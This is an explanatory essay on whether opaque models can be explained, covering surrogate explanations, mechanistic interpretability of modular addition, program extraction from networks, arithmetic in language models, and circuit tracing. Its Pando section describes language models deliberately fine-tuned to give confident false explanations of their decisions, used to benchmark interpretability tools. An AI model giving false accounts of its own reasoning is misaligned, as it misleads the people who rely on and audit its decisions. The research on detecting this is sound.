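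That defence doesn't help the borrower, who has two different explanations of her refusal. She would need a way to tell which is better, and the usual tests are unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether six quality scores, including their own, rated the intact version higher. Two of them, which reward explanations for concentrating on a few features, rated the damaged version higher about two times in three. A third, infidelity, worked when the damage was random noise, but usually rated the damaged version higher when the researchers had shuffled the explanation's values. The best score rated the intact version higher 98% of the time.

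### Turning explanations back into predictors

Selbæk and Hammer propose a test based on the idea that an accurate account of what a model does with each feature should contain enough information to reproduce the model's outputs. For SHAP, they plot each feature's contributions against its values and average them into a curve. To predict a new case, they read one number off each curve and add the numbers up. They fit only the overall level, so the result depends on what the explanation contains.

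The researchers tested this on 13 real tabular datasets and nine synthetic designs, with random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They scored the rebuilt predictors by R², which is 1 when a predictor reproduces the model's outputs perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always predicting the average output. On the real data, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Shuffling the values on the SHAP curves lowered the score to −0.416, so the score depends on the content of the explanation. LIME's score rose to 0.762 when the researchers used a regression to rescale each curve, so much of its shortfall was due to scale.

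They also measured how well each predictor ranked the real outcomes, on the datasets with a yes-or-no outcome.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average) | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

A GAM (generalised additive model) adds up one curve per feature, so a person can read all of it. Selbæk and Hammer say their results "lean the other way" from Rudin. The opaque models were the most accurate, and the SHAP explanations contained nearly as much information about the outcomes as the GAM did. In their view, a user can keep the opaque model's accuracy and lose little of what a transparent model would show. They add that this doesn't settle the debate, because a fidelity score doesn't measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

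The results support a weaker conclusion. No experiment in the study combined an opaque model with its explanations or showed an explanation to a person, and 0.895 is the AUC of the rebuilt predictor alone. The explanations also omit interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, because a sum of separate curves cannot represent them. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the opaque models' lead, the gap between 0.917 and the additive models, to these interactions.

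In the bank's table of default probabilities, missed payments alone add 10 points and high debts alone add 20, so the other 40 of the applicant's 70 points come from the interaction between the two. SHAP splits those 40 evenly between the features, so the result doesn't show her that most of the increase came from the combination. If the bank chose the forest because it picks up such combinations, the borrowers it treats differently as a result get the least informative explanations. Rudin could accept every figure in the study and reply that the GAM's AUC is 0.017 lower, or about 17 fewer correctly ranked pairs in every 1,000, and that its curves are the whole calculation.

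### How a model might work

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) puts Rudin's complaint in terms from the philosophy of science, arguing that a surrogate offers a "how-possibly explanation". Such an explanation describes one way the opaque model might produce its outputs, which may not be the way it does.

Doboszewski and Elder don't conclude that astronomers should insist on transparent models. In one project they discuss, volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images, and an opaque classifier trained on their work found 2,487 more. Scientists checked these and confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to know how the classifier worked, because people could check what it found. They think courts are different, since a defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a decision.

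Their label is fair even for a perfect copy. One program might square a positive whole number by multiplying it by itself, and another by adding up odd numbers (the square of 4 is 1 + 3 + 5 + 7). The two programs always give the same result, so each is a copy of the other with 100% fidelity, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other.

Whether this matters depends on what someone wants to know. If a borrower asks whether her debts counted against her, the bank can answer by rerunning the real model with lower debts. But someone would have to look inside a program to learn whether it squares numbers by multiplying or by adding odd numbers, because both methods give the same output on every run.

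## Can a readable algorithm be recovered from a small neural network?

A program's source code shows which operations it performs, but a trained neural network has only weights. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out a network's computation from those weights. Its best-known success is on modular addition, the arithmetic used for clock times, in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock.

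Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock has modulus 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do modular addition with modulus 113. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs for training and the rest for testing.

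Their network is a transformer, the type used in large language models, but with only one layer. Each number reaches it as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 6 comes after 5. The network looks up each symbol's embedding, a list of 128 learned values. A step called attention then blends the two embeddings in proportions that depend on the inputs. The blend goes to 512 units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs it, or outputs zero if the sum is negative. A final set of weights turns these outputs into a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the network gives the answer with the highest score.

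The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". A memorised table can't answer a sum that isn't in it, so by then the weights had to contain some general method.

### A sum of cosines

Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding arranges the numbers around several circles. On a circle of frequency 1, each number sits one step on from the last, with 113 steps to a full turn. On a circle of frequency 14, it sits 14 steps on. The embedding holds the cosine and sine of each number's angle, and the middle of the network adds the angles of the two inputs with an identity from school trigonometry:

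$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

A matching identity gives the sine. A full turn brings an angle back to where it began, which takes care of the remainder. The output weights then compare the total with the angle of each candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Here $k$ runs over the frequencies, and $\alpha_k$ is how much each one contributes. For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so every cosine has its maximum value of 1.

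In a smaller case, with modulus 7 and frequencies 1 and 2 weighted equally, the correct answer to 5 + 4 is 2, and it gets the highest score.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total score | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

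With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.38. With both frequencies, it leads by 1.60, because wrong answers that score high on one circle score low on the other. With modulus 113 and a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

### Testing the account by ablation

The formula, with its five weights fitted to the data, explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores. But as with surrogates, a good fit to the outputs doesn't show how the model produces them. Nanda and colleagues therefore also used ablation, removing or replacing part of the network's computation and measuring the effect on its outputs. If their account is right, the network should still work when everything the account leaves out is removed, and fail when the parts it includes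 are removed.

The table gives the network's loss after each change. Lower is better, and a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the outputs of 433 units with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Pass on only ten signals from the units, a cosine and a sine per frequency | 0.00000012 |
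| Remove those ten signals and pass on the rest | 5.27 |

The network does worse than guessing when the ten signals are removed, but improves slightly when everything else is removed, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. This is much stronger evidence than Burrell had when she looked at pictures of a digit-recognition network's weights and saw no method. The account is still incomplete, since 79 of the 512 units didn't fit the formulas well enough to be included. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a useful control by also removing frequencies drawn at random. It reports that two networks with modulus 31 both depended on their leading frequencies, though one spread that dependence over more of them.

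The recovered algorithm also showed that the network's sudden improvement on the test followed a long period of gradual change. Nanda and colleagues tested saved versions of the network, first with only the five frequencies and then with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method developed while the test results hardly changed. Then weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers, and the test results jumped. However, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and their measurements relied on knowing which frequencies the finished network would use.

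*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that scored 0.40% because their training data contained so many wrong answers. Idealised networks built from the wave patterns in the original networks' weights scored 95.8%. Some of that accuracy must come from the idealisation, but the patterns themselves came from the original networks.

None of this explains why gradient descent finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that training doesn't have to discover waves just because they can solve the task. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each unit, and the starting weights largely determine which one dominates. This helps explain the learning algorithm, which is a separate problem from reading the trained model.

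### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on the same task with modulus 59 and found a second algorithm. They called the first one the Clock because it adds angles. Adding angles requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. They also built a variant whose attention was fixed to weight the two embeddings equally, and it still learned the task perfectly.

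The variant uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and both midpoints are on the line from 2 to 8. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices.

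The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums differ. In the formula for the scores, this appears as an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a-b)}{59}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{59}\right)$$

The extra factor is 1 for two equal numbers but only 0.027 for two numbers 29 apart at frequency 1, so the right answer then scores barely higher than the others. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the variant to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on the pairs that the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%. For the single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared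 with 75% for the Clock formula.

Small design choices seemed to decide which algorithm a network learned. Stronger attention favoured the Clock, and wider layers favoured the Pizza. But many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had properly circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study. Understanding the Clock therefore doesn't explain how small networks do modular addition in general.

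Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different. They downloaded networks published by Zhong and colleagues and examined all the units of one frequency together. In the supposed Clock network, the signals entering those units formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network. The researchers found the same similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks, and they conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one algorithm in both, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided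 by 7. Each frequency in the networks narrows down the candidates in a similar way.

The two networks did differ on Zhong and colleagues' tests. In the Pizza network, slightly changing one input's embedding had almost the same effect on the scores as slightly changing the other's, but in the Clock network the effects often differed. So part of the dispute is about how much two computations can differ and still count as the same algorithm, which measurements alone won't settle.

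### From networks to programs

Finding the cosines took a great deal of manual work. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system meant to automate that work by turning a trained network into a Python program. MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. It looks for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then checks whether the hidden states fall into separate clusters. If they do, it can label the clusters with whole numbers or bits, make a table of how each state leads to the next, and search for a short formula that reproduces the table.

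For a network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden states fell into four clusters, which stood for the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. The core of the resulting program is two lines:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The incoming digits are `c` and `d`, the carry is `b`, and the output is `a`. The first line gives 1 if an odd number of `b`, `c` and `d` are 1, and the second carries a 1 if at least two of them are. This is the method children learn for column addition. Michaud and colleagues also used a program verifier to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing could not show. The proof applies to the network only to the extent that the network behaves like the code.

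MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only example inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

| Kind of task | MIPS succeeded | MIPS failed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total with a modulus | Modulus 3 | Moduli 4 to 8 |
| Whether the last few bits contain an odd number of 1s | Last 2 or 3 | Last 4 |
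| Sum of the last few numbers | Last 2 to 7 | None |
| Most frequent digit so far | None | All three versions |
| Smallest or largest number so far | None | Both |

Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in all 30 failures the network worked but its algorithm couldn't be recovered. They give two main reasons. Sometimes the clusters were too blurred, and a few wrong entries in the table were enough to make the search for a formula fail. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent digit, the network stored information in continuous quantities that don't form clusters.

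A program recovered from a network can still be hard to read. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplifying steps produced lines such as `next_a = -b+c+190`. With those steps, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for recovering readable programs from small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, then deletes every line it can without changing the answers much. It turned one network that finds the most frequent character in a string into a program of 16,201,616 lines, then cut that program to three. The short program counts each character and picks the one with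 the highest count.

The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, training produced networks that still worked on the longer inputs, and the method could extract a program from these. It failed on the networks that did not work on longer inputs. On a second set of tasks, recognising strings that follow formal rules, the method succeeded for 9 of the 14 networks that worked on longer inputs and none of the three that didn't.

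This result partly answers Wolfram, who suspected that trained systems often have no method to find. Networks were often readable if they had learned a general rule, but not if they relied on something less general. However, Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as a success if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs, so a "successful" program can still differ from the network on up to one input in ten.

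### How many algorithms fit one network?

So far, this section has called an explanation "the algorithm" if it passed the researchers' tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether more than one explanation can pass. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively.

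Even a simple function like XOR can be computed in several ways. One method checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. When both inputs are 1, the first method's intermediate results ("at least one is 1" and "both are 1") are both true, while the second method's are both false. Both methods output 0, so only the intermediate steps can show which one a network uses.

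Researchers usually start by looking for a circuit, a subset of a network's units and connections that runs from input to output and reproduces some behaviour. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each unit in those circuits with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the unit's values. They found an average of 535.8 valid labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

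The researchers also tried starting from the algorithm. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for groups of units that could stand for the intermediate steps. A group passed if the algorithm and the network gave the same output after the researchers changed a step in the algorithm and made the matching change in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

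As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

These totals count the same recipe twice if it appears in two places, so the network contains fewer than 45,543 different ways of computing XOR. XOR is also an undemanding test for a circuit, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, while an explanation of modular addition has to account for 12,769 sums. Still, if even two recipes pass every test, it is doubtful that either should be called "the algorithm". Researchers can claim only that they found *an* algorithm that fits the network, under tests they can name. Choosing the simplest one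 doesn't solve the problem, because Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation either.

### Prediction without a unique algorithm

Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If several accounts of a network all predict what it will do, a person can use whichever is easiest.

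I think this reply works where the accounts agree, but changing the network can make them disagree. The Clock and Pizza formulas pick the same answers for the intact network. After Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, only the Pizza formula predicted which sums the network would get wrong. An engineer who planned to shrink the network would therefore need the right account, even though either is enough for computing sums.

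Rudin's warning about surrogates also applies here. Two accounts of a bank's network can predict the same refusal but differ on whether the borrower's age counted against her.

Recent studies of language models disagree about how serious this problem is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that it persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that circuits with different parts do the same job and are interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that the alternative circuits were not interchangeable. That study varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and traced the effects through to the statement a company would file with a regulator. If the circuits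 do differ in function, a company could file the one that made its model look best without falsifying any test it reported.

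## Do large language models run algorithms that people can read?

The networks that learned modular addition had only a few layers and a single task. Large language models have billions of weights and learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in huge amounts of text. They still learn to add, and researchers can look for the exact methods of addition that people already know, so arithmetic is a good test of whether models at that scale learn readable methods.

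### Two accounts of addition

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for an algorithm for arithmetic in four models with 6 to 70 billion weights and concluded that there wasn't one. They used activation patching, which meant running a model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replacing one component's output with its value on another problem, and measuring how far the answer shifted. They found that a few attention heads in Llama3-8B copied the numbers to the end of the prompt. Blocks of units in the second half of the network then produced the answer, and about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get it right.

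Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important unit's activity for every pair of numbers. One unit responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when it fell within some range. No single rule is specific to 158, but 158 satisfies many of them, so their small contributions add up. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the most important units to categories they had drawn up from the plots.

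They tested the explanation by switching units off. Removing all the units of one category lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that category applied to, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 well-chosen units per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The problems the model got wrong also had plenty of relevant units, but those units gave the right answer slightly weaker support.

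Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion after studying three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They argue that the models use a form of the Clock, the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues found in a one-layer network. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

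In their account, a model represents a number $a$ by nine quantities:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ and }\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\quad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

This is a line plus four circles, which the researchers call a helix. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, the one with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 100 gives the rough size. The numbers 64 and 164 have the same position on all four circles and differ only in their position on the line.

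To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced its internal representation of that number with the formula's version of the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own representation of the right number and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The formula had no such effect when they shuffled the numbers before fitting it.

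Kantamneni and Tegmark also found roughly where each stage takes place. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices of the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Units in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and units in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for possible answers. They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, though they suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities behind the Clock.

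### Do the two accounts conflict?

Much of the evidence for the two accounts is compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's important units respond in waves, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A unit that responds to every second value of the first number can be described as a wave of period 2, as in their account, or as the heuristic "the first number is even", as in the other. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 65 is high for a band of results around 65, so it resembles a rule for results between 50 and 80.

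Researchers disagree about whether these units carry out one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations and found that about 45% of the important units for each operation were unique to that operation. The helix formula also works less well beyond addition. A generic nine-number summary of the representation did better on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. They also report that the sum's helix had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their models.

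So people can read in outline how these models add, but neither team has a program that a verifier could check on every input, like the two lines that MIPS recovered for binary addition. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the important units' inputs with values from their fitted formulas, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

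A user can show a language model a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", add one without a label, and often get the right label back. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt while its weights stay the same. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the network carries out gradient descent on the examples as it processes them. If so, the opaque model contains a learning algorithm simple enough to do by hand.

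The proposal rests on a piece of algebra. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on examples with inputs $x_i$ and targets $y_i$. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is then

$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where η is the learning rate and $x_i \cdot x$ multiplies the two inputs feature by feature and adds up the results. Attention does something very similar. It compares the current item with each earlier item and adds up information from the earlier ones in proportion to how well they match. A simplified "linear" attention layer with the right weights computes exactly this formula.

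In the bank's loan example, the attention layer and one step of gradient descent give the same prediction. The past borrower's inputs (missed payments and debts) were 1 and 2 and her loss was 5. The new borrower's inputs are 3 and 1, so their match is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The attention layer multiplies the learning rate of 0.1 by the past loss and the match, which gives 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 2.5. After one step of gradient descent the weights are 0.5 and 1, which give 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2.5.

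Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small networks on randomly generated regression problems. A single linear attention layer learned to make nearly the same predictions as the layer they had built by hand, so training can find this solution.

Lingfeng Shen and colleagues objected in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) that this is weak evidence about real language models. The small networks had trained only on in-context regression, and the hand-built weights don't resemble those of a model trained on text. The sum in the formula is also the same in any order, whereas a language model's answer can change when someone reorders the examples in its prompt. Gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time does depend on their order, but when Shen and colleagues compared it with in-context learning in LLaMA-7B, the two responded differently to reordering,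 and their outputs differed in other ways too.

Later work has weakened the claim further. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2024), by Gilad Deutch and colleagues, found that untrained networks, which cannot learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones on the usual measures of similarity to gradient descent. It also pointed out that gradient descent updates an early layer using what the later layers did with its output, whereas a network reading a prompt computes the early layers first. Deqing Fu and colleagues argued in 2023 that even for linear regression, trained transformers behave more like a faster method related to Newton's than like gradient descent. The original work establishes that a transformer can run a learning algorithm on its prompt. Whether models trained on ordinary text do so is still unproven, and the direct comparisons are mostly evidence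 against plain gradient descent.

### Circuit tracing

Both arithmetic studies started from a task with known solutions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed a method for explaining individual outputs when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. One obstacle is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's blocks of units using a much larger set of "features". A penalty during training keeps most features inactive at any moment, and many of the active ones correspond to concepts people recognise.

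Researchers substitute the features for the units to build a replacement model, a surrogate that stands in for the original model's internal steps but keeps its attention heads. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers made this test harder by leaving out prompts on which the original was at least 80% confident.

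A replacement model that matches the original only half the time is not accurate enough to explain a given output, so Ameisen and colleagues make a separate version for each prompt. They add a correction wherever the replacement's values differ from the original's, and they reuse the original's attention pattern. The corrected replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt. As with LIME, the match holds only around one input, and the researchers warn that the two models may still reach the same output by different mechanisms.

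They draw an attribution graph from this version. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the remaining errors and the possible outputs. Each arrow's value is the activity of the node it leaves multiplied by the weight of the connection, so a feature with activity 2 and a connection weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the next feature. The values of the arrows entering a feature add up to its total input.

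Ameisen and colleagues use the name of a made-up organisation as their worked example. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features respond to being inside an acronym that already has its N. "National" has almost no effect in the graph. The researchers suspect that this word mainly helps direct attention, which their method doesn't explain because it takes the attention pattern as given.

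The published diagram of this example is much tidier than the graph. Pruning usually removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then group similar features by hand. To test the result, they change a feature's activity in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. They report general agreement with some deviations.

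Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They say it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one success, 36 + 59, some features estimated the rough size of the sum while others computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. That resembles both accounts of arithmetic in other models. Even so, Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, its announcement of the research, that its developers don't understand how models do most of the things they do.

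### Reading the intermediate results

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, introduces a way to see some of a model's intermediate results as words. The researchers calculated how a small change in the internal values at each layer would affect the score of every token the model might output, at that point or later in the text, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. The resulting "Jacobian lens" turns the model's state at any layer into a ranked list of words that the state makes more likely. The researchers call the patterns associated with these words the J-space.

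Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 outputs "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered "6". On 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

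The lens also works on arithmetic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of Opus 4.5's list at successively later layers. The lens shows the result of each step but not how the model got from, say, 21 to 42, which is the kind of operation the two studies of arithmetic tried to explain. Swaps also worked poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that the lens doesn't match.

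The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal values, and many tasks don't depend on it. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping line lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

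Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports an experiment in which researchers suppressed the strongest patterns in the J-space, the readable part of the model. Multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero, but the model could still write fluently and find facts in a passage almost as well as before. The J-space therefore matters a great deal for some tasks, but a list of its contents leaves out most of the model's processing.

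### Recovering a rule that researchers planted

None of these studies could check its account against a known right answer, because nobody knows how a commercial language model works. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training known rules into models. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion weights, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten-field descriptions similar to loan applications. Each of their 720 versions followed a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields.

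The researchers also controlled how the models explained their decisions. They trained some to give the true reason and others to give a confident but false one based on irrelevant fields, and they gave the rest no training in explanation. This matters because an interpretability tool can seem useful even when simply asking the model would have revealed as much.

For each model, an AI system received ten cases with the model's decisions, and sometimes the output of one tool, and tried to work out the model's rule. A second AI system applied the proposed rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the share of the model's decisions that the second system predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

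| Help beyond the ten cases | No explanation training | Trained to explain truthfully | Trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
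| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when the model had learned to answer truthfully, but was slightly worse than no help when it had learned to answer falsely. The only internal methods that helped consistently were gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each field, and relevance patching, a refinement of gradients. The logit lens (a simpler predecessor of the Jacobian lens), the learned features and circuit tracing did not help reliably.

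Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, after allowing for which field it was and its value. It explained only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, because those mostly depended on which field was being scored. The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It tested 78 variants and gained one or two points over relevance patching.

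Even the best tools did only slightly better than a simple program that had no access to the model's internals and assumed only that the rule was a decision tree. That program scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. No method scored above 61% on rules that used four fields. However, relevance patching was better at naming the relevant fields than at finding the thresholds, and those names might well be enough for a refused applicant.

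The benchmark may be somewhat unfair to circuit tracing, because it used ready-made features that predate the fine-tuned models and may represent a newly planted rule badly. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that testing a 2-billion-weight model with synthetic rules is far from a real audit. They still find the failures worrying, because real models won't come with ten labelled fields and a short rule to find.

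### Full understanding or useful findings

Researchers disagree about how to respond to results like these. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, now leads a Google DeepMind team that has given up full reverse engineering as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that researchers should start with a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first, and measure progress on a task that could show the method to be useless. By that standard, relevance patching is useful in Pando even though it doesn't recover an algorithm.

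In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of understanding networks fully. He thinks a fix based on a real understanding of the cause is more likely to hold in new situations. He also sees signs of progress. For example, OpenAI has trained networks with most of their weights at zero, and these use much smaller circuits for simple tasks. Full understanding is hard even for a tiny network, since Méloux and colleagues found thousands of valid explanations for one that computes XOR.

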